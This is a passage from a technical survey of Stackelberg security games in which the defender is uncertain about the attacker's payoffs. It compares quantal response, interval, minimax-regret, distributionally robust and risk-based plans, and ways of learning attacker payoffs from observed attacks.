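3. Integrate over r. The last two factors integrate to 1/S, so a(t) = exp(λA(t)) / S.

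This is the quantal response formula. An attacker who makes no errors but whose payoffs the defender only partly knows therefore has the same attack probabilities as an error-prone attacker whose payoffs the defender knows. The defender cannot tell from a single attack which kind of attacker made it. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept that the noise can be either an error in calculating a payoff or something real that the model leaves out.

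They also show that a good fit can mean very little. If the analyst can choose the noise distribution freely, quantal response can match any set of choice frequencies in a single game, however often people play it, even if the noise is independent across options. Requiring the same Gumbel distribution for every target rules out some behaviour, but the analyst then needs a reason to believe in that distribution. *Time will tell* (2018) describes a data set on risky choices in which the conclusion depended on the assumption about noise. Alternatives to expected-payoff maximisation did better when the size of the noise was held constant, but not when it could vary.

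### How to tell unknown payoffs from mistakes

One test is to watch the same attacker choose repeatedly under the same defences. Suppose two targets have no protection, the defender estimates their prizes at 6 and 4, and λ is 1. Both models give the first target an attack probability of 0.88. If the uncertainty is about a fixed attacker type, ten attacks will all fall on the same target. If the attacker makes a new random error in each choice, the chance of this is 28%.

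The test works only if the defender knows that one attacker is behind all the attacks, because ten attackers with fixed but different tastes would also produce a mixture of choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely see one person make the same choice many times, so they pool choices from different people. In the data it examines, differences between people are a good explanation for the patterns that seemed to contradict simple models of noisy choice. Repeated attacks can also mislead the defender in the other direction, because an attacker who misreads the coverage the same way every time will look like a fixed type with unusual payoffs.

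Changing the coverage is another way to distinguish the two. More coverage reduces the effect of the defender's uncertainty about the prize for a successful attack, because the attacker is less likely to receive it, but does not reduce noise in the choice itself. Signorino (2003) derives the general rule in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*. When each action has a certain outcome, the two kinds of noise give identical choice probabilities. When outcomes are uncertain, the model multiplies noise in each payoff by the probability of that outcome, but does not scale noise in the action.

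The table continues the example, assuming that failed attacks are worth nothing and that both targets have equal coverage. It shows the probability that the attacker chooses the target with the larger estimated prize.

| Coverage of each target | Unknown prizes | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.55 |

If the defender doesn't know how much attackers value each target, covering all targets equally leaves each attacker's ranking of them unchanged. If attackers make mistakes, equal coverage makes their choices more random, because it shrinks the gap in expected payoff between targets but not the noise. Two models that fit the attacks under the current plan equally well can therefore give different predictions for a new plan.

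This test also has limits. Some attackers may value attacking a particular target even if the attack fails. Coverage does not reduce that part of the payoff, so it would look like choice noise to the defender. If the payoff from a failed attack is also unknown, that uncertainty matters more as coverage increases.

The distinction affects how much intelligence about the attacker helps the defender. In the earlier example with one guard, learning the attacker's gain at target 1 would cut the expected loss by 0.50. If the defender already knew that gain and only the attacker's mistakes were unpredictable, more information about the attacker's aims would not reduce the expected loss. Evidence about how often the attacker makes mistakes could still help, because it would improve the estimate of λ.

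### The cost of favourable tie-breaking

A quantal attacker does not break ties in the defender's favour, as a strong Stackelberg plan assumes. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, work out the cost:

1. Tied targets have the same A(t), so a quantal attacker hits each of them with the same probability, whatever λ is.
2. As λ grows, the probability of an attack outside the tied group falls to zero.
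3. The defender's expected payoff therefore approaches the average of D(t) over the tied targets. The strong Stackelberg calculation had used the highest D(t) in the group.

The defender's loss is the difference between that highest value and the average. In the four-target game introduced at the start, all four targets are tied. The defender expects −0.5, but the average against a quantal attacker is −2.08 at every λ.

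Unknown payoffs can have the same effect. In the guard example, the point-estimate plan tied two targets, and its expected loss of 3.2 was the average of the losses at those two.

The usual remedy, a small shift in coverage that breaks the tie, barely influences a quantal attacker. In the four-target game with λ = 1, moving one percentage point of coverage away from target 1 raises its attack probability from 25% to 26%. To make one target ten times as likely to be attacked as another, the defender must make the attacker's expected payoffs for the two differ by about 2.3/λ. Removing all protection from target 1, while keeping the other three equally attractive, creates a difference of 2.4. The attacker then chooses target 1 with probability 79%, and the defender's expected payoff is −1.24, which is better than −2.08 but well short of −0.5.

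Scheduling constraints can cause a similar problem even when the attacker never makes mistakes. Guo and colleagues tested ten groups of random games in which each resource had to follow a fixed schedule. In 18% to 38% of the games in each group, the strong Stackelberg payoff was higher than any the defender could secure with small adjustments to the plan.

### Testing quantal plans when the attacker model is wrong

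Rahman and colleagues tested whether planning for a quantal attacker helps when the defender has the wrong model of how the attacker chooses. In their game, a defender places a decoy in a computer network, and the attacker sees the probability of a decoy at each node but not where it is. They used networks of 8 and 16 nodes, both based on the same eight real vulnerabilities in software and devices. The larger network includes copies of some machines, as real networks do. They scored the vulnerabilities in each network with two versions of a standard severity scale, which gave four games.

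In each game, the researchers computed quantal plans for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each plan against attackers whose true λ was one of the same six values. The quantal plan beat the strong Stackelberg plan in all 144 comparisons.

The gains came mainly from ties. The table shows what the strong Stackelberg plan achieved in the two 16-node games.

| Severity scale | Tied nodes | Payoff with favourable ties | Payoff against quantal attackers |
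|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version | 5 | −76.9 | about −77.4 |
| Older version | 9 | −63.1 | about −80 |

The defender's loss from a tie depends on how much the defender's payoffs differ across the tied nodes. They differed by 1.3 points with the newer scale and by almost 29 with the older one. With the newer scale, the quantal plan put decoys on the same five nodes as the strong Stackelberg plan, with nearly the same probabilities. Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal plan to do better by spreading decoys more widely, but its advantage came from small adjustments among the tied nodes.

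These adjustments gained only 0.03 to 0.49 points in that game, or at most about 0.6%. The paper's larger reported gains, from 46% to 175%, come from a separate test with 25 settings of the game's payoffs and costs. The quantal plan did better in all 25. But percentages are a poor measure here, because they depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Averaged over the six attackers in the newer 16-node game, a quantal plan raised the defender's payoff from −77.44 to −77.25, or 0.25%. Adding 77 to every payoff would change nobody's choices but would make the same improvement 43%. Each of the 25 settings also had its own payoff scale. The paper emphasizes the consistency of the results, "not the magnitude".

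The researchers also tested one plan, built for λ = 2, against 18 attackers in the newer 16-node game, many of whom did not follow the logit formula. It beat the strong Stackelberg plan against 12 of them, including attackers with normally distributed noise and attackers who accepted any target close to the best. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who chose whichever near-best target hurt the defender most. The two plans effectively tied against two attackers. The λ = 2 plan did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, who concentrated on a single best target, either because they chose at random only occasionally or because they assumed that the decoy was equally likely to be anywhere.

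The defender does not seem to need a precise λ in this game. A plan that averaged over all six values did only 0.03 points better than the plan for λ = 2. Because Gumbel noise can represent unknown payoffs, the quantal attackers can also represent attackers who always choose their best target but whose payoffs the defender has slightly wrong. The results therefore also give some support for planning for payoff uncertainty, provided the errors at different targets are independent.

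All the attackers were simulated, and all the games came from one family with a single attack. Values of λ from experiments with people also do not transfer easily to these games. Laboratory payoffs typically run from −10 to 10, while a successful attack in these networks can be worth about 100 to the attacker. A λ of 0.77, typical of people in the laboratory, would correspond to less than 0.1 here, well below the lowest value in the 144 comparisons.

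### Experiments with human attackers

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, avoid modelling mistakes at all. Their method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker does not choose the best target. If b is the attacker's best target, the plan must satisfy, for every target t that is not fully covered,

D(b) − D(t) ≤ β × [A(b) − A(t)]

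With β = 1, an attacker's mistake can never lower the defender's payoff by more than it lowers the attacker's. The rule also covers ties, because an attacker who chooses another tied target loses nothing, so the defender must not lose anything either. The plan in the four-target game breaks this rule, since the attacker loses nothing by switching from target 1 to target 4, but the defender loses 4.17. A very large β gives the strong Stackelberg plan, and β = 0 gives the plan with the best guaranteed payoff.

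They compared MATCH with a quantal plan in an online game in which three guards protect eight gates. Participants saw the coverage and both sides' payoffs, chose a gate to attack, and could earn money for doing well. The 363 participants played 8,823 games. Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and the quantal plan in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52.

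The quantal model also predicted people's choices badly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 cases. Pita and colleagues then estimated a separate λ for each of 15 payoff sets, with values from 0.01 to 1.39, and tested new plans. MATCH won 8 of the 15 comparisons, and the other 7 were inconclusive. However, all 15 payoff sets came from the 42 cases that MATCH had already won, so the results do not show how much improving the estimates of λ would help in general.

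Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit formula but changed what it assumes people value. They replaced the expected payoff A(t) with a weighted sum:

w₁ × c(t) + w₂ × A_unc(t) + w₃ × A_cov(t)

From earlier games they estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, with λ set to 1. Raising coverage by ten percentage points therefore put people off as much as reducing the prize by 2.7 points. The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of the 100 payoff sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

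Plans based on the new model also did better than MATCH.

| Attackers and game | New model wins | No significant difference | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The new plan had a smaller advantage, five wins to three, over an improved MATCH that used the same weighted sum and a tuned β. The experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose somewhat better than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77 in the ordinary quantal model, but were far from perfect. Against the experts, the new plan did better than a plan designed for perfect attackers in all 22 payoff sets, and significantly better in 19.

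These results suggest that some of what the ordinary quantal model treats as random mistakes is a predictable difference in how people weigh risk and reward. A defender could learn about this difference, as it could about unknown payoffs. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), which reuses the 2013 data, names other influences the model leaves out, such as a target's position on the screen and learning during the experiment. The remaining variation could come from mistakes or from differences between people, and Nguyen and colleagues had too little data on each person to fit individual models.

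Some mistakes may also depend on what the defender does. In experiments with human cyber-attackers, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) found that features designed to exploit loss aversion drew attackers towards fast but risky options and made them lose time. A single fixed λ cannot represent mistakes that the defender can provoke. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, list several alternative models based on psychological experiments and note that researchers do not agree on which one best describes people.

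## What if no single distribution can be justified?

A defender with little evidence and few experts may be unable to justify any prior. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues write in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (2014) that in counter-terrorism a prior can be nearly as hard to assess as the payoffs themselves. Such a defender may still be able to say which payoffs are possible. But without probabilities, the defender can't calculate a plan's average result and needs another way to compare plans.

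### Intervals instead of distributions

In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld and colleagues give each attacker payoff a lowest and a highest possible value and say nothing about what is likely in between. They find the worst result of a given coverage plan as follows:

1. For each target, calculate the attacker's expected payoff twice, once with both payoffs at the top of their intervals and once with both at the bottom.
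2. Call the largest of the bottom values R. The attacker can always get at least R.
3. Any target whose top value is at least R could be the attacker's best choice. A rational attacker will never choose the others.
4. The plan guarantees the defender the lowest D(t) among the targets that could be best.

The worst-case plan is the one with the highest guarantee. It doesn't rely on favourable tie-breaking, because a tied target counts as one the attacker might choose.

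In the earlier guard example, where c is the coverage of target 1, the defender expects to lose 10(1 − c) from an attack on target 1 and 4c from one on target 2. If V, the attacker's gain at target 1, can be anything from 2 to 10, the worst-case plan is c = 5/7, where both losses are 2.86.

The interval is too wide to help here, since this plan limits the loss to 2.86 for any V. If the interval were narrower, so that V could not exceed 7, the attacker would never choose target 1 once c was above 7/11 (about 0.636), and the defender could limit the loss to about 2.55.

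Intervals combine easily with other kinds of error. In their work on combining uncertainties, Nguyen and colleagues widen the range of each target's value to the attacker to allow for guards who stray from the plan and attackers who misread it. If V is at most 7 but the attacker may misjudge each target's coverage by five percentage points, the defender must raise c to about 0.686, and the guaranteed loss rises from 2.55 to 2.75.

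Giving each payoff its own interval ignores links between payoffs. In the bank and grid example, bank theft is worth between 2 and 10 to the attacker and grid sabotage between 0 and 9. The interval model allows both payoffs to be at their lowest together, but that would require the weight on money to be both 0 and 1. The defender can rule out this impossible combination by taking the worst case over the weight instead of over each payoff.

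Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, take this approach to the attacker's attitude to risk. They guard against every risk-neutral or risk-averse attacker, and assume that each attacker has the same attitude to risk for all payoffs. In their example, two targets each have 50% coverage. The attacker's payoff at target 1 is 1 if the attack succeeds and −2 if it fails, and at target 2 it is 2 or −1. All these attackers prefer target 2, because its payoff is higher whether the attack succeeds or fails. Under a model with a separate interval for each payoff, the attacker could choose either target. Qian and colleagues also prove that the defender can ignore the attacker's attitude to risk if the game is zero-sum.

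### Finding the worst-case plan

Bayesian games with many attacker types are NP-hard, but the interval model has a fast algorithm. Kiekintveld and colleagues turn the problem round and ask how much coverage the defender would need to guarantee a given payoff:

1. Choose a payoff D* halfway between one the defender can guarantee and one that is out of reach.
2. Assume that a particular target sets R. Give it just enough coverage for an attack there to leave the defender with D*, and calculate R.
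3. Give every other target the smaller of two coverages: enough for an attack there to leave the defender with D*, or enough to push its top value below R.
4. If any of these targets still has a bottom value above R, add coverage until it does not, so that the assumption in step 2 holds.
5. If the total coverage is within the defender's resources, D* is achievable. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with another target. If no target works, D* is too high.
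6. Halve the remaining range of payoffs and repeat until it is narrower than a tolerance ε.

In the guard example, limiting the loss to 3 requires 70% coverage at target 1 and 25% at target 2, which one guard can provide. Limiting it to 2.5 would require 75% and 37.5%, which is more than one guard can provide. The lowest achievable limit is therefore between 2.5 and 3, and repeatedly halving that range approaches 2.86.

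With n targets, each check tries up to n assumptions and examines n targets for each. The search needs about log(1/ε) checks, so the running time grows as n² log(1/ε). In the experiments, the algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact mixed-integer program took to solve games with 300.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also used intervals as a shortcut when the distribution is known. They replaced each payoff distribution with an interval extending a chosen number of standard deviations either side of its mean. They then scored the resulting plans against attackers drawn from the full distributions, using 300 random games of each of the three kinds in the 2011 experiments. The interval plans did better than greedy Monte Carlo with uniform distributions and slightly worse with Gaussian ones, especially when uncertainty was large. The interval plans were also much faster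 to compute. The point-estimate plan did poorly throughout.

Greedy Monte Carlo is only approximate, so the interval method's success with uniform distributions does not show that a defender is better off ignoring probabilities. The tests also favored the interval method, because Kiekintveld and colleagues tried eight interval widths, from 0.6 to 2 standard deviations either side of the mean, and reported the best for each setting. They argue that a defender could do the same, since the algorithm is fast. But a defender needs the distribution to score the widths, so this does not help a defender who lacks one.

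### When caution is expensive

With V uniform between 2 and 10, the worst-case guarantee raises the defender's expected loss by only 0.05. The increase is much larger if the worst case is unlikely. Suppose V is 3 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05. The best plan is then c = 3/7, which deters the common type from attacking target 1 but leaves a loss of 5.71 against the rare type. This plan has an expected loss of 1.91, while the worst-case plan still has one of 2.86, so the guarantee adds 0.94.

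Caution also wastes resources if it sends the guard where protection achieves little. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets. At every target, a successful attack is worth between 0 and 10 to the attacker and a failed one between −4 and 0.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Gain from covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 11 |
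| 3 | 3 | −5 | 8 |

The worst-case plan always keeps the guard at target 1, because that is the only way to guarantee a payoff of at least −6. If the attacker's payoffs are independent and have the same distribution at every target, attacks will be split evenly between targets 2 and 3, and the defender's expected payoff will be −5.5. Covering all three targets equally would raise it to −3.78.

### Minimax regret

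Nguyen and colleagues propose judging a plan by how far it could fall short of the best plan for the attacker's true payoffs. Let v(c, A) be the defender's payoff when an attacker with payoffs A responds to coverage c. The plan's largest regret is

MR(c) = max over possible A of [ max over plans c′ of v(c′, A) − v(c, A) ]

The minimax regret plan makes this number as small as possible.

In the three-target game, the worst-case plan of always guarding target 1 has a largest regret of 11. This occurs if the attacker cares only about target 2 and loses nothing by failing there. A defender who knew this could guard target 2 almost all the time and get nearly 5, but the worst-case plan leaves that target unguarded and gets −6. The minimax regret plan guards the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22. This reduces the largest regret to 6.2 but lowers the defender's guaranteed payoff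 from −6 to −6.66.

Minimax regret is not always the better compromise. In the guard example, a defender who knew V could limit the loss to 4V/(V + 4). A plan's regret is its loss minus this amount. The table compares four plans when V can range from 2 to 10.

| Plan | Coverage of target 1 | Expected loss if V is uniform | Largest expected loss for any V | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, V = 6 | 0.600 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
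| Minimax regret | 0.630 | 2.99 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.688 | 2.81 | 3.12 | 1.42 |
| Worst case | 0.714 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.52 |

Here the minimax regret plan does worse than the worst-case plan on both measures of loss. It protects target 1 less to avoid wasting protection there if V is small, regardless of how likely that is.

Minimax regret is also harder to compute, because there are infinitely many payoffs and alternative plans to consider. Nguyen and colleagues start with a random sample of these and find the plan with the least regret over that sample. They then search for the payoffs at which that plan has the most regret, add them to the sample and repeat. The search is approximate, because the problem can have several local optima.

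### Which payoff to investigate next

A defender who can narrow some of the intervals can use regret to decide where to start. Unlike the value of perfect information, described earlier, regret does not require a prior. In the guard example, the minimax regret plan has its largest regret when V is 2 or just above 6.8. Learning that V is at most 8 would therefore not reduce the maximum regret. Learning that V is at least 4 would allow a new plan that cuts the maximum regret from 1.19 to 0.67.

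A defender who uses the worst-case plan should instead investigate the upper end of the interval. Learning that V is at most 8 would cut the guaranteed loss from 2.86 to 2.67, but learning that V is at least 4 would not change it. The choice of criterion therefore affects both where to put the guard and which intelligence to collect.

Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, in *Making the most of Our Regrets*, use regret to plan drone flights over a wildlife park, where rangers are unsure how many animals live in each area. Their method assumes that poachers make mistakes, as in quantal response models, and works as follows:

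1. Find the minimax regret plan, the payoffs at which its regret is largest, and the best plan for those payoffs.
2. For each target, multiply the attack probability by the defender's payoff under both plans, and compare the results.
3. Fly the drone over the targets that account for most of the difference.
4. Narrow the intervals with the new data, and repeat until the budget runs out or the regret is acceptable.

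In the two-target example, the largest regret is 2.20, and target 1 accounts for slightly more than half of it. The rule is a shortcut based only on the current worst case, because weighing every possible finding from every route would take too long.

### Guarding against a set of priors

A defender may know something about the probabilities without being able to settle on one distribution. A distributionally robust plan guards against a set of priors, P, by choosing the coverage that maximises

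min over p in P of Σ p(s) × D_s(c)

where D_s(c) is the defender's expected payoff at the target that attacker type s would choose. If the set contains a single prior, this gives the usual Bayesian plan. If it contains every distribution over the types, the result is the worst-case plan for those types. According to Sinha, Ananthanarayanan and Kroer developed distributionally robust commitments in 2022 to protect a leader who is unsure of the follower's utility model.

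Suppose again that V is either 3 or 10, and let q be the probability that it is 10. The plan c = 3/7 has an expected loss of 1.71 + 4q, while c = 5/7 has an expected loss of 2.86 whatever q is. The first plan is better as long as q is below 2/7, or about 0.29. A defender who is sure only that q is between 0 and 0.2 should therefore choose c = 3/7, which keeps the expected loss to at most 2.51. If q could be as high as 0.4, the robust choice is c = 5/7.

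For a fixed plan, the expected payoff changes linearly with the type probabilities, so the worst prior is always at an extreme of the set. In this example, the defender needs to check only the highest and lowest values of q.

### Doubt about the prior and dislike of large losses

A defender may choose a cautious plan because they are unsure of the probabilities. Another may trust the probabilities but choose the same plan because they consider a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad.

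Suppose the second defender knows that q is 0.05. Under the plan c = 3/7, there is a 3% chance of losing 10 and a 41% chance of losing 4. With coverage just above 5/7, the defender never loses 10 but has a 71% chance of losing 4. A defender who considers a loss of 10 more than about eleven times as bad as a loss of 4 should choose the higher coverage. A defender who cares only about average losses but thinks q could be anything up to 0.4 should also choose it. Evidence that q is 0.05 would change only the latter defender's choice.

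The mathematics can hide this difference. The entropic utility described earlier, which gives more weight to bad outcomes, has a second form:

−(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θX)] = min over q of { Σ q_k X_k + (1/θ) × Σ q_k log(q_k/p_k) }

Here p_k is the stated probability of outcome k, X_k is its payoff and q_k is an alternative probability. The right side takes the worst average payoff over all alternative probabilities, with a penalty for moving away from the stated ones. The same formula can therefore describe someone who dislikes bad outcomes or someone who fears that the stated probabilities are wrong.

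*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (November 2026) uses the formula to represent attitudes to risk. Its probabilities are for environmental outcomes, such as where animals will be, not for attacker types. Sinha studies a broad class of these attitudes, in which spreading risk never makes a player worse off and adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises utility by that amount.

Sinha proves that an equilibrium always exists if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, but that the leader cannot always induce that response by slightly changing its plan. He gives two conditions under which the follower has exactly one best response to each plan, so there are no ties to break. Roughly, the follower must strictly benefit from spreading risk, and different mixtures of its equally good actions must give different payoffs in at least one environmental outcome. Entropic utility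 meets the first condition. Some other common measures do not, including conditional value at risk, which averages the worst outcomes.

Even finding a plan within a small fixed margin of the best is NP-hard. Sinha therefore compares an exact program with a gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction that most improves it. The gradient method's guarantee holds only if one of its runs reaches the global optimum. In simulated games with up to 400 targets and a one-hour limit, the two methods found plans of similar quality. The gradient method finished much sooner on small and medium games, but neither method was consistently better on the largest.

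Sinha also built a game from 1,592 elephant locations in Lobéké National Park, grouped into ten targets. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best plan moved protection towards the places where elephants appeared most often. On later data, plans that allowed for risk did essentially no worse than plans that ignored it. They did clearly better in some cases where each patrol could visit only one target, but hardly better where patrols could visit several. The poachers were simulated, so the test does not show how risk-averse real poachers are.

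### Comparing whole loss distributions

Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, put a distribution of losses in each cell of the game's payoff matrix instead of a single number. They study long, stealthy intrusions into computer networks, where experts often rate risks as low, medium or high and disagree with each other.

An average can hide that disagreement. If low, medium and high losses count as 1, 2 and 3, a panel split evenly between low and high has the same average as one that unanimously says medium. Rass and colleagues prefer the unanimous medium because it carries less chance of a high loss. For ratings like these, they choose the option with the lowest probability of the worst category, and compare the next category down only to break a tie.

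To compare two numerical losses, they take the averages of L, L², L³ and so on for each loss L, and prefer the loss whose averages are lower from some power onwards. High powers magnify the largest losses, so the comparison depends on the upper tail. They prove that, for every amount above some threshold, the preferred loss is less likely than the other to exceed that amount.

The method treats the game as zero-sum, so it doesn't need the attacker's payoffs. The usual zero-sum guarantee holds as long as the attacker uses one of the attacks on the defender's list.

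The ordering can require a large sacrifice to avoid a tiny risk. In the guard example, a defender following it would choose coverage just above 5/7 even if the chance that V is 10 were one in a million. The defender would accept an expected loss of 2.86 instead of 1.71 to remove a less than one-in-a-million chance of losing 10. The ordering ranks a certain loss of 9 above any gamble with a chance of losing 10, however small.

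Another drawback is that the defender must choose a cut-off above which losses are accepted or insured. Fictitious play, a standard way to solve zero-sum games in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's past choices, can also fail to converge. The 2022 paper corrects an earlier version and explains that its remedy finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, which gives priority to avoiding the largest losses.

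Their worked example shows another difficulty. Six experts rated two defences against two attacks, though not every expert rated every combination. The table shows how many said the remaining risk would be high.

| Attack | Patching software | Turning off services |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Remote access | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Rass and colleagues recommend patching 87.5% of the time and turning off services the rest of the time. Against remote access, the probability of a "high" rating is then 0.875 × 3/5, or about 53%. Patching 63% of the time would keep that probability to 38% against either attack. The recommended plan differs because it depends heavily on how they chose to smooth the ratings into continuous curves before comparing them. Where the experts mostly agree, the curve has a tall, narrow peak, and the method compares the height of the curves at the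 "high" rating instead of the share of experts who chose it.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that worst-case plans discard knowledge. If an analyst thinks that V is probably near 3 but could be 10, an interval from 3 to 10 doesn't record that values near 3 are more likely. A defender who then chooses c = 5/7 acts as if V = 10 had a probability of at least 2/7, although nobody has argued for that probability.

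The bounds are also judgements, and a guarantee based on them may fail if they are wrong. Suppose an expert says that V cannot exceed 7, and the defender sets coverage just above 7/11 to limit the loss to 2.55. If V is really 8, the attacker chooses target 1 and the expected loss is 3.64, which is more than the 2.86 the defender could have guaranteed without the expert. Kiekintveld and colleagues argue that intervals are simpler for experts to specify than distributions, but an interval takes the same two numbers as a uniform distribution. They also acknowledge that there is no obvious way to choose the width when intervals stand in for distributions. A set of priors has the same problem, because someone has to decide which priors to include.

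Relying on a single prior is still risky despite these objections. A defender who is confident that V is 3 and chooses c = 3/7 will lose 5.71 on average if V is 10. A defender who has a prior but doubts it can compute both plans and see how much the guarantee adds to the expected loss under that prior. In the guard example with a uniform prior, the guarantee adds little and protects against the prior being wrong. If the prior instead gives V = 3 a probability of 0.95, the guarantee is worthwhile only if the chance of V = 10 could plausibly be several times higher than it is under the prior.

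## Can the defender learn the attacker's payoffs from past attacks?

A defender who expects several attacks can treat each one as evidence about the attacker's type. Using Bayes' rule, the defender multiplies each type's prior probability by the probability that this type would have made the observed attack, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If every type always attacks its best target, the attack rules out the types that would have chosen a different target. This is how theft at the bank narrowed the range of motives in the bank and grid example.

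In the earlier example with one guard, V is the attacker's gain from a successful attack on target 1, and the defender thinks it is uniform between 2 and 10. The attacker chooses target 1 if V is above 4c/(1 − c), where c is the coverage of target 1. At c = 0.6 this threshold is 6, so V is between 6 and 10 if the attacker chooses target 1, and between 2 and 6 if the attacker chooses target 2. All values in that range are still equally likely. The defender would learn nothing more about V from further attacks by the same attacker under the same coverage.

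### What an attack reveals

An attack shows only that, under the current coverage, the attacker valued the chosen target at least as much as any other. The defender has to change the coverage to learn more. If V is between 6 and 10, setting c to 2/3 moves the threshold to 8, and the next attack halves the range again. After ten such attacks, the range would be less than 0.01 wide.

Such experiments raise the expected loss on the current attack, by 0.39 when the defender moves from c = 0.688, the best plan for a single attack, to 0.6. In return, the defender learns whether V is above or below 6, which lowers the expected loss on each later attack by 0.19, as calculated earlier. Staying at c = 0.688 would also teach the defender something, but would save only about 0.05 per later attack, because the likely result is an attack on target 2, which rules out only values of V above 8.8. If the defender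 learns nothing further, the experiment reduces the total expected loss only when at least three more attacks will follow from the same attacker.

The defender remains uncertain about the attacker's payoffs at targets that are never attacked. Suppose the attacker expects 2.4 from the chosen target, and a third target has 90% coverage. If failed attacks are worth nothing, a successful attack on the third target could be worth anything up to 24 to the attacker. The defender could narrow this range by lowering coverage there until an attack came, but few defenders would try that at a target they must not lose.

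If attackers make mistakes, an attack makes some types less likely without ruling them out. Suppose V is either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and the attacker follows the quantal response formula with λ = 1. At c = 0.6, one attack on target 1 raises the probability that V is 8 from 50% to 69%. Repeated attacks under the same coverage are now informative, because how often the attacker chooses each target depends on how much he prefers one to the other. If 69% of a long series of attacks fell on target 1, the defender could infer from the formula that V is 8.

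*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves a general version of this result. If the leader can see the probability with which the follower chooses each action, it has to try only as many plans as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. A perfectly rational follower reveals less, and in the worst case the number of observations needed grows exponentially. The advantage of learning from a follower who makes mistakes depends on having the right model of those mistakes, and ordinary quantal response predicted people's choices badly in the experiments described earlier.

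Sometimes the defender cannot see the attack directly. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that manages many small power sources. The company secretly makes small changes to their output and checks whether the voltage responds as expected. It uses the results to update its beliefs about the attacker's method, aggressiveness and stealth. The attacker's aims could still be unclear, because these traits describe how the attacker behaves.

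### Learning by trying commitments

In 2009, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, turned this kind of experiment into an algorithm for a leader who knows nothing about the follower's payoffs. They assume that the follower has a single type and does not try to mislead the leader, either because it is short-sighted or because a new follower with the same payoffs arrives each round. In a security game, the possible plans divide into regions with flat boundaries, one for each target the attacker might choose. The algorithm finds the boundaries:

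1. Try random plans until every target whose region is large enough has drawn an attack.
2. For each target, start by assuming that any plan might lead to an attack there.
3. Try a plan that could still belong to either of two regions.
4. Search along a line from that plan to one that drew a different response, halving the distance each time, until a boundary is found.
5. Locate enough points on the boundary to reconstruct it, rule out the plans on the wrong side for each target, and repeat from step 3 until no regions overlap.

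The defender can then compute the best plan with one linear program per target, as in a game with known payoffs.

Suppose the defender has d possible assignments and there are k targets. Let L be the number of bits of precision needed, and ignore regions that fill less than a fraction ε of the space of plans. With high probability, the algorithm finds all the remaining boundaries after a number of attacks that grows as

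(k log k)/ε + d × k² × L

With one guard, ten targets, 20 bits and ε = 1%, this comes to about 22,000 attacks, ignoring constant factors. A computer network might see that many automated intrusion attempts, but no counter-terrorism agency will ever have a record of that many attacks.

Later work reduced the number of attacks the defender needs to observe in security games. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), the defender also starts with no prior information and learns from responses to randomised deployments. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) needed a number of attacks that grows as n³ for n targets, but showed that in general Stackelberg games the number of responses needed must grow exponentially with the number of leader actions. The method in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) maps one region at a time. It draws a random plan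 outside the regions it has already mapped, then tests the corners of its estimate for the new region.

In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues cut the number for security games to roughly n. They prove that, among plans that waste no coverage on targets the attacker would not choose, the best one for the defender also gives the attacker the lowest payoff. The defender can therefore search for that plan without mapping every region. If the attacker hits target t under some trial plan, the best plan must cover t at least as heavily, since otherwise attacking t would give the attacker more than it got in the trial. Each attack raises the lower limit on one target's coverage. In the guard example, this amounts to the repeated halving described above.

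The result requires that coverage affect the attacker's payoffs at a rate neither too low nor too high, and that any target the attacker might choose be the best choice under a substantial range of plans. Like the 2009 algorithm, the method learns the payoffs of one fixed attacker.

### Regret when attackers vary

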